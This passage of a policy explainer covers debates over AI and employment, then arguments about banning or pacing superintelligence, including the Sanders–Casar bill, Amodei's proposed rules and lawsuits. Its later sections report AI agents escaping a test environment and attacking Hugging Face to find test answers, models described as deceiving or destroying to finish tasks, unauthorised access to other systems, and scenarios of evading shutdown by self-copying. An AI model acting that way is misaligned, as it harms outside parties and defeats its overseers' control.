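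The best reply to Smith is that some kinds of steering need very little prediction. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it is hard to target complementary AI "in the abstract", and propose changes to taxes and public spending instead. They argue that the US tax code puts a much heavier burden on firms that hire people than on firms that buy software to replace them. Suppose a clerk costs $50,000 before tax and software for the same work costs $52,000. If taxes add 20% to the cost of the clerk and 5% to the cost of the software, the firm pays $60,000 for the clerk or $54,600 for the software. It therefore buys the software, even though the clerk costs less before tax and the firm would keep the clerk if the tax rates were equal.

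Congress could equalise the tax rates without appointing a panel or guessing how anyone will use AI. That answers both of Smith's objections, but only for a modest kind of steering. Equal taxes would stop the government from favouring automation, but they would not lead anyone to invent the spacecraft tool, and firms would still replace workers whenever software was cheaper without a tax advantage.

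The government could go further in health care, because it is already the biggest customer. Public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health in 2023. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public programmes, could set payment rates for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI, so that nurse practitioners could take on some of the diagnosis and treatment that doctors do now. Officials would be judging a particular tool in a particular job, which is much easier than predicting the effects of AI in general. But they would still be choosing who gains, and doctors' associations have for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more. The spread of electronic records shows that federal money can get hospitals to adopt a technology, but not that officials can pick one that makes workers better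 off.

Part of the case for steering has weakened since February. Acemoglu and colleagues argued that AI would usually do better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because it can help a worker despite making mistakes but has to be almost flawless to replace one. At the time, agents failed almost all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so employers usually had to keep a professional involved. Many projects no longer require one. As agents become more reliable, employers will find it more profitable to do without the worker, and governments will have to offer larger incentives to persuade them otherwise. The argument for equal taxes has weakened less than the argument for collaboration, because it does not depend on AI being unreliable.

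### The charge of vagueness

Axios says the signatories broadly agreed on the statement because it is short and vague. Smith refused to sign it for the same reason. He thought the organisers might later publish specific proposals, and that if he signed this statement, people would associate him with those proposals whether or not he signed them too. He compared the statement to the politician's fallacy: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this. Andrew McAfee, who has written with Brynjolfsson about technology and work for 15 years, edited the text instead of signing it.

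Tyler Cowen's signature shows how little the statement committed people to. He and Acemoglu both signed its call to steer AI towards complementing people. Two days after its release, Cowen recorded an interview with Acemoglu for Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), and they discussed what pro-worker AI actually means.

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks there was no hidden programme behind the statement. He called it "a request for research funding" and said that any academic economist could agree with it. In his view, its real function was publicity, because AI companies need investors to believe an economic revolution is near, and a letter with an urgent title, signed by 16 Nobel laureates, helps maintain that belief regardless of its content.

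The companies were certainly involved. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that Korinek helped organise the statement while on leave from his university to lead Anthropic's economic research on transformative AI. But Karpf gives no evidence that the organisers meant to promote the industry. The timing would also be odd for a coordinated campaign, since The Next Web reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had been softening their predictions of job losses days earlier. Even if the warning is useful to AI companies, it could still be correct.

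A more practical worry is that politicians will fill in the missing details themselves. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, an essay published on the day of the release, predicts that they will miss the careful wording and hear only that they must do something. Its example is the European Union's 2016 data protection law, which was meant to protect consumers but led to greater market concentration. American politicians already had other proposals to choose from, including a moratorium on data centres and a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. The statement gives no reason to prefer wage insurance to either.

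Brynjolfsson said he wanted economists and policymakers to take the disruption more seriously. He told *The New York Times* that he worried "we're not going to be ready for the tsunami that's coming". A short text with famous names suits that purpose better than a list of policies, which many of the signatories would not have endorsed.

The response since then appears to be mostly research and individual advocacy rather than a joint programme. In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published a revised study of young workers in exposed jobs, based on more data. *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026), published in *Nature* the same month, presents Acemoglu's side of the argument and urges developers to build tools that amplify human expertise. Smith has said he will consider signing if the organisers say which policies they want.

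## The case for waiting and responding as job losses appear

People who reject "We Must Act Now" may still expect AI to matter a great deal. The economist John Cochrane said on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that he hopes AI will define this age as the steam engine defined the 1830s. In an X post quoted by Axios, he objected to policymakers steering AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". He would let people use AI and deal with job losses if they come.

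### Cochrane's test for a new rule

Cochrane wants anyone who proposes a regulation to first document a market failure, then show how the rule would fix it and consider how regulators could fail. A market failure is a case where free trade between people wastes resources or harms someone outside the deal. He complains that nobody behind the statement has named one, beyond the thought that AI "could do something".

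Job loss usually fails the first step, because a shop's owner and customers may gain more from a cheaper machine than the cashier loses. A polluting factory passes it easily, because the neighbours breathe the smoke without compensation.

Acemoglu and colleagues named a possible failure, wasteful automation that firms still profit from, but without an estimate of its size, their case for steering falls short of the documentation Cochrane's test requires. The case for unemployment insurance is much stronger. Private insurers struggle to sell it because the people most eager to buy are those who expect to lose their jobs, and because many people claim at once in a recession. A compulsory public scheme also covers people who don't expect to lose their jobs, and a government that can borrow can pay the claims in a recession. So a person could apply Cochrane's test strictly, reject steering, and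 still want better unemployment benefits.

The market-failure test leaves out fairness. If AI makes a country richer but halves its translators' pay, no market has failed, yet voters may think the translators should get some of the gains.

In a 2024 essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane responded to Acemoglu's warning that society is complex and that disrupting it can have unforeseen consequences. He agreed but drew the opposite conclusion, because regulators can't foresee the consequences either. He added, in a line quoted by the Hoover Institution, that most regulation comes "as we gain experience with a technology and its side effects". This is a good objection to steering AI, but not to unemployment benefits, which don't require anyone to predict its effects.

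### How many people already lose and find jobs

Cochrane recalled, without being sure of the numbers, that about 2.5 million Americans lose a job every month and 2.6 million get a new one. He argues that if so many people can find work, those displaced by AI can too. He thinks people who fear permanent unemployment are committing the lump-of-labour fallacy, which assumes that the amount of work is fixed, so any work machines do is lost to people.

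The official figures partly support Cochrane, who understated how many people change jobs but overstated how many lose them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026), employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026, and 5.3 million left their jobs, twice the turnover he remembered. But 3.4 million of those who left had quit, and employers laid off or dismissed only 1.6 million. The October figures were almost the same, according to EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026).

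Whether the economy could absorb AI's effects depends on how fast they come. If AI displaced five million workers evenly over five years, monthly job losses would rise by about 83,000, or 5%. If it did so in a single year, they would rise by about 417,000, or 26%. Cochrane expects the change to be slow, because even the biggest technologies of the past did not push growth close to 10% a year.

Slow displacement could still be hard on people whose occupation is shrinking. A cook who leaves one restaurant can often find work in another, and such moves are part of the monthly turnover, but a translator may have no similar job to move to. Layoff counts also leave out graduates who never get a first job.

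Hiring is also weak. The Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026) describes a "low-fire, low-hire" market, in which most people with jobs are secure while newcomers and the unemployed struggle to find work. In October employers advertised the most jobs since May 2024 but hired slightly fewer people than in September. Cochrane's argument depends on employers hiring displaced workers, and a low layoff rate does not show that they will.

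### Why lasting damage may be the wrong thing to plan for

The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group that favours light regulation, accepts in *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* that young workers in some professions face real pressure. AI is good at the structured work that firms used to give beginners, such as summarising documents and writing routine code. But the centre says it is too early to tell whether firms will go on hiring fewer beginners or are just adjusting. Earlier office technologies destroyed some entry-level work and eventually created other kinds. The centre concludes that designing policy around permanent damage "would be premature".

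If the squeeze on junior jobs is temporary, young people need income and perhaps training for a year or two, and a law that made firms keep their old junior roles could slow the creation of new ones. If it is permanent, professions will need another way to train their senior people. A government that guesses wrong could spend years subsidising the wrong thing. But young people need help now, and income support would be useful in either case.

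The centre recommends "strategic forbearance", which means enforcing existing law, updating rules that predate AI, and avoiding new mandates while the technology is changing quickly. Its longer brief, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, adds that where the law has real gaps, agencies should try pilot programmes, waivers and conditional approvals before imposing permanent measures. It also recommends investing in skills, because in experiments AI has often helped inexperienced workers most.

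Much of the centre's evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, before AI agents could complete many freelance projects. The centre also points out that the effects of electrification and computing often took years or decades to show up in economic statistics, because firms had to reorganise before they gained much. It therefore warns against drawing confident conclusions from short-run data "in either direction". If AI follows the same pattern, people who wait for the data could see little change while employers are preparing large cuts.

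Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the evidence on AI's current effects as inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that particular groups have been harmed. Inconclusive evidence is a reason to be wary of expensive, permanent programmes, but it doesn't show that workers are safe.

### McAfee's edit of the economists' statement

McAfee, in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), called his edits to the statement textually minor.

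| Subject | "We Must Act Now" | McAfee's version |
|---|---|---|
| AI's progress over ten years | "may become radically more powerful" | "is likely to become radically more powerful" |
| Size and speed of the change | An "unprecedented transformation", larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster | Comparable to "previous world-changing technologies", though benefits and shocks "might come quickly" |
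| Good and bad effects | Possible risks, including large-scale job displacement, then possible opportunities | Definite "major gains in living standards", then "new risks, harms, and disruptions" |
| What to do now | Understand the economics, and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" | Understand the economics, and build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" |

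McAfee is more confident than the organisers that AI will become powerful, and doubts only that it will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. He put the benefits first because he thinks AI already has a bad enough public image, and he fears economists could lose the argument over technology as they lost the one over free trade.

The last row contains his main objection. He calls the original wording "upstream governance", or placing controls on a technology before anyone knows its effects. He prefers permissionless innovation, under which people may build and sell new technology without prior approval and governments deal with any harms afterwards.

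Under upstream governance, a company with a new AI program that prepares tax returns might need a licence before it could sell the program, or have to persuade an agency that the program would not put too many accountants out of work. Under permissionless innovation, the company could start selling at once. The laws on fraud and negligence would still apply, and the government would help accountants if and when they lost their jobs.

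McAfee argues for holding off on controls because the harms may turn out to be small, existing institutions may be able to handle them, and some of the new measures may be bad ideas. Cochrane adds a danger specific to chatbots. He thinks officials with the power to approve a chatbot before release would test it on politically sensitive questions, such as who won the 2020 election, and end up censoring its answers.

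In his version, McAfee still says that people "must act now". A government can't respond quickly to job losses unless the means to do so already exist, so he too is asking for work before the harm appears. The original wording also covers measures that have little to do with upstream governance of AI. Its "institutions" could include a better unemployment office, which McAfee and Brynjolfsson could both support while still disagreeing about the licence.

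Critics of waiting reply that legislatures respond slowly. One of McAfee's readers pointed out that Congress had still not acted on social media's harms to children after more than a decade. If lawmakers are as slow with AI, displaced workers could go without help when they most need it.

### Who gains from early rules

Cochrane argues that when governments steer a new technology, they usually slow it down to protect somebody. Taxi drivers wanted protection from Uber, and now there is pressure to protect Uber's drivers from Waymo's driverless cars. The people who gain from protection are easy to find and have a strong reason to lobby, while passengers who would have had a cheaper ride each lose a little and may never know it.

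He suspects AI companies of similar motives. A company may spend $100 billion on a model that is out of date within months, so it has a lot to gain from rules that keep rivals out. Compliance costs can keep rivals out even when nobody intends it. If a licence costs $1 million, a company with $10 billion in sales spends 0.01% of its sales on it, while a start-up with $5 million in sales spends 20%. The International Center for Law & Economics makes the same argument about differing state laws, because a firm's legal costs rise with the number of states it sells in, however little it sells.

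This is a good reason to be suspicious when a large company asks for licensing, but it is less convincing as a claim about everything governments do. When his interviewer, Ryan Bourne, brought up the US government's advance orders for mRNA vaccines, Cochrane agreed that they were "a great one". He also credited the government with good basic research. In both cases officials spent public money and left other people free to build and sell what they liked. Cochrane's exceptions therefore give some support to economists who want to use public purchasing to encourage tools that complement workers, but none to those who want to restrict other tools.

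### Nuclear power, modified crops and the 2023 pause

Cochrane says vague fears shut off nuclear power for a generation, and blames them for expensive electricity and climate change. The history only partly supports him. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, regulators added many safety requirements, which made reactors slower and more expensive to build.

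Officials imposed those requirements after an accident, so they were responding to events, as Cochrane recommends. This suggests that a late response can be excessive too, especially when people are frightened. Government steering also did not always destroy nuclear power. In 1974 the French government launched a huge building programme, and reactors have supplied most of France's electricity since the 1980s.

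Genetically modified crops are a better example. European governments stopped approving new ones in the late 1990s, mostly out of fear for health and the environment, and European farmers still grow very few. American farmers now plant modified seed on more than 90% of their maize and soya fields. Europe gave up the benefits of these crops, and after about 30 years scientists have found no good evidence that the approved ones are more dangerous to eat than ordinary crops.

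Cochrane also mentions rice genetically modified to supply vitamin A, which many poor children lack. The Philippines approved it for farming in 2021, about two decades after scientists first produced it, and a court blocked it in 2024. Opposition and regulation caused some of that delay, but scientists also needed years to raise the vitamin content and breed varieties that farmers would want. The feared harm from modified food was also speculative, whereas machines did put the hand-weavers out of work.

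McAfee's example is the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He wonders how many of its signatories still think a pause would have been a good idea. But no major laboratory paused, so the example provides no evidence of what happens when governments restrict AI too early. A pause would probably have delayed useful products by some months, and nobody can say whether the laboratories would have used the time to make their systems safer. The letter warned about losing control of AI at least as much as about job automation, so it offers little guidance on how to help displaced workers.

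Genetically modified crops are the only one of these cases in which governments clearly restricted a technology early and were worse off for it. This example should worry anyone who wants to ban or license AI to save jobs. It has no bearing on unemployment benefits, because a government can pay an accountant who has lost a job without stopping anyone from selling tax software.

### Doing nothing, removing barriers and getting ready

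"Wait and see" can mean at least three different policies. One is to do nothing. Smith allows that this may be the right economic policy, because the AI that companies are building may already complement workers well, and a large intervention could leave workers worse off. Solon, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, argues more firmly that past programmes to help workers change jobs did little for them and raised costs for everyone else. If he is right, his objection also applies to programmes introduced later, once job losses appear.

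Cochrane would rather remove barriers to hiring. He says it can cost $100,000 to dismiss someone in Europe, so employers there avoid hiring. If an employer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a new worker won't be needed in two years, that dismissal cost adds $25,000 to the expected cost of hiring them. If AI makes businesses less sure what staff they will need, that chance rises, and so does the expected cost. A law against AI layoffs could therefore keep some people in their jobs while making it harder for everyone else to find one.

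Restrictions on layoffs could raise or lower total employment, because they discourage both hiring and dismissals. The United States has few such restrictions to remove. In nearly every state, employers can dismiss most workers without giving a reason, yet hiring is still slow. Cochrane's argument is therefore more useful there as a warning against new restrictions on layoffs than as a plan for helping displaced people. Lawmakers could do more about other barriers, such as licensing rules that keep people out of an occupation and housing costs that keep them out of cities with jobs.

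The third policy is to build the capacity to respond, as McAfee suggests. The pandemic showed why that takes preparation. Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits rather than a percentage of each person's former wage, partly because many states' old computer systems could not calculate the percentage. Many people received more than they had earned at work, while others waited weeks for any money. A government that wants to react "in real time", as Cochrane puts it, needs systems that can find the right people and pay them the right amount.

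Those who would wait for job losses to appear and those who would act now recommend much the same policies. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* advises against new schemes such as a universal basic income and would rely on unemployment insurance, which every state already has and which works for any kind of shock. The National Employment Law Project's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* says governments should not wait for a crisis, but it asks for improvements to the same insurance. It notes that bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements since 1980. Tawil, who wants policymakers to start now, proposes better data and trials of wage insurance. The International Center for Law & Economics also recommends trials where the law has gaps.

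*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* makes a political case for preparing early. It suggests that a rise of two percentage points in unemployment would cause a serious backlash if the public blamed AI, and that politicians without good plans would then adopt bad ones. It urges AI companies to publish data on how people use their systems, to help develop policy triggers, and to leave the design of any larger settlement until later. In the United States, a two-point rise would put more than three million more people out of work. Lawmakers who wanted help to arrive before the backlash would have to set their trigger below two points.

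## The case for stopping or slowing superintelligence in advance

People who want to stop or slow superintelligence doubt that a government could fix the harm afterward, as it could with job loss. They argue that its makers may be unable to control it, that people who lost control might never get it back, and that there may be no second attempt. The argument doesn't require certainty. Someone who gave the first claim a one-in-three chance, and each later claim one in three if the earlier ones held, would put the risk of permanently losing control at about 4% and might still think that far too high.

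Advocates of stopping AI development cite the same incidents as those who only want to slow it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

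### Whether its makers could control it

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, not by writing goals into it. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation, and a model that has only learned to satisfy its developers' tests can score just as well as one that does what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods.

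The July attack fits this worry. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the company, alleging that it removed the usual safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed signs that agents had already escaped. If he is right, ordinary rules on safe testing might prevent similar attacks.

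Negligence is a better explanation for how the agents got out than for what they did next. Bonta's own complaint describes OpenAI's models as unpredictable and often willing to deceive or destroy to finish a task. A company that is careless with today's agents may also be careless with stronger ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a broader objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risk very small. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this. Neither can point to a test, because no superintelligence exists. The incidents do show that the leading companies don't reliably control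 the systems they already have.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

A system that could plan better than people might foresee their attempts to shut it down, then copy itself onto machines they don't control. Researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind wrote that AGI could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity", a passage quoted in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

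The best objection is that intelligence alone does not give an AI system power, because the system would also need money, computers, electricity and people willing to act for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can limit how much power they hand over, however capable the system is.

So far, the incidents have not come close to permanent loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that nobody was hurt in July and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could recover even from that. The loss would be permanent only if the damage kept growing with the models' abilities until nobody could reverse it. The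 claim that it would has the least evidence behind it, but the objection to it assumes that people would notice in time, and OpenAI was slow to notice in July.

### Whether there would be a second attempt

Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed what had gone wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not learn to control a superintelligence that way, because the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again, and methods that worked on weaker systems might not work on a stronger one.

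There may also be little time to learn if AI systems speed up their own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic also warns that full self-improvement could increase the risk of people losing control.

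Code is a poor measure of research, though. Engineers can ship eight times as much code without having eight times as many good ideas, and they still have to wait for experiments to finish. In Hong's test of everyday work at the research group Epoch AI, no model met the group's standard for employees. But the sceptics' position has weakened since June. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

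A better objection is that the 2026 incidents were early failures that people survived and can study. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If those lessons carry over to stronger systems, developers will have many chances to learn from failures before they build a system whose failure people might not survive.

People who want to slow down and people who want to stop disagree mainly about how much of what developers learn will carry over to superintelligence. Those who think developers could learn enough in an extra year or two have good reason to want a slower pace, while those who think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence expect that a delay without a ban would only postpone disaster.

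### The 2025 statement and the Sanders–Casar bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement did not specify how to judge whether scientific consensus existed, so people who expected consensus within five years and people who never expected it could both sign.

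Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want a ban with no such end point. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* announces the introduction, and the Associated Press covered the unveiling that day. MeriTalk gives the date as 3 September, but that was the date of the announcement, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, called the legislation "forthcoming".

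The Act would permanently ban developing or deploying a superintelligence, which it defines as a system able to exceed people across most domains or to disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI that falls short of superintelligence until a new federal regulator had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

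At first, the pause would affect companies much more than the ban would, because no company has a superintelligence to give up. The pause has no fixed length. Congress would have to fund the regulator, the Senate would have to confirm someone to run it, and officials would have to write the rules. The Department of Homeland Security was running within months of the law that created it, but Congress built it mostly from existing agencies, and an AI regulator would have far less to start from.

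That regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of scientists. It would monitor frontier models from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. If someone built a superintelligence, the department would oversee its destruction. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement and prohibits the use of AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

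A company that broke the ban or the pause could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that would dissolve the company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders's office compares with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Act would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent other countries from building a superintelligence.

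Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill's chances in Congress were poor in September, when Republicans controlled both chambers. Democrats won control in November, but unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", could also veto it.

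### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, makes a much smaller request. Its 1,171 signatories work for frontier AI companies and include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to set the pace of automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

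The signatories believe no company or country can safely slow down alone. If one laboratory stops for a year and its rivals carry on, it loses its lead and the dangerous system still arrives at about the same time. All the laboratories might prefer a slower race, but each needs to know that the others have slowed down too, and the signatories say the tools to arrange this do not exist.

They disagree about how useful such tools would be. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter.

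Companies might also break competition law by agreeing among themselves to slow down. One lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to do so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei acknowledges some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

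### Amodei's plan

Like Andrew McAfee, Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so researchers would have learned little about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he had concluded that the models were worth studying and were improving too fast. He wrote that even an extra year or two before they reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, but Trump refused a slowdown.

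In November Amodei proposed that Congress write five rules into law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or approved outside testers would examine models, with the power to block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one.
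- Companies could not train or deploy increasingly capable models unless they met matching safety standards.

In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each generation of models helps build the next, a 90-day wait would limit developers to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six, even if AI could build each one overnight. If people still needed a year to build each generation, the wait would add only two or three months, so it would matter more as AI took over more of the research.

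### The companies' own pauses

Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). Constantin reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress is too slow. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on future models, as an experiment.

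Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is only about a tenth of the shorter delay he thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to require. Both gaps support his argument that one company can't do enough alone.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said it would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, and it resumed on 1 October. Also in September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

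Sanders's office had complained earlier in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had promised to stop if their models became unsafe but had taken no meaningful steps to back up that promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken some, but they alone decided when to stop and when they were ready to resume.

### Why prohibitionists think pacing is too weak

Sanders says that someone racing towards a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Four to six generations a year could be very fast, but longer waiting periods would meet that part of his objection without a ban.

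Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that approving models one by one is bound to fail, even with a longer wait, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They say companies would carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

This is the most serious objection to Amodei's plan, but it also applies to part of the Sanders–Casar Act, because the new department would review advanced models one at a time once the pause ended. Only the ban avoids relying on safety tests, though officials would still have to judge which systems it covered.

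Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's rules but doubts they would be effective. He thinks a company could write risk assessments that satisfy the law without being frank, and he says laboratories have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, calls Amodei's essay very good but does not trust Anthropic to lobby for it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported, an industry draft from October, included none of the essay's proposals. The bill would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than a federal law and that he will make his five rules a top priority.

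### Why Amodei opposes a general pause

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is a reason not to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included every relevant country, which Sanders and Casar hope to achieve through international agreements. If he would, he and they disagree mainly about whether such an agreement is possible.

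The benefits of AI would be a reason to avoid even a worldwide pause. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long pause would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. A delay of a year or two would lead to far fewer of these deaths than a permanent ban, and some of the cures might not require superintelligence.

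That leaves Amodei's belief that AI can be safe, and his promise to stop if it can't. Anthropic would be judging its own product, and its stock market debut in November gave it even more reason to continue. Investors did not seem worried by the new plan, as the shares rose about 9% on the day he published it. A financial interest doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it is a good reason to want someone outside the company to decide when to stop.

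### The lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court in San Francisco. They want a judge to freeze the development of more advanced models until safety measures catch up. Congress had not imposed such a freeze when they sued.

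The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts order a company to stop them. According to Bot Mutiny, they call five practices unlawful. Two are recursive self-improvement and developing AGI or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means endangering a community's health or interfering with its use of property.

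To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this requirement may not be their biggest obstacle.

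Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it harder for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. Using them as evidence also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about risks in future, because plaintiffs can quote their warnings against them.

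The judge would have to decide whether a disputed risk justifies stopping work at five large companies, and could easily conclude that this is a decision for legislators. A freeze also would not bind the companies' competitors in China. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling as of 13 November. Three days later, California sued OpenAI under the same law over the July attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's case is easier to make because the attack has already happened.

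## The case against binding limits on superintelligence

Opponents of binding limits argue that a rival country would build superintelligence first, that limits would delay large benefits, that today's leading companies would use the rules to keep out competitors, or that the danger is exaggerated. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's first AI czar and now co-chairs his council of science and technology advisers, has made a version of all four arguments.

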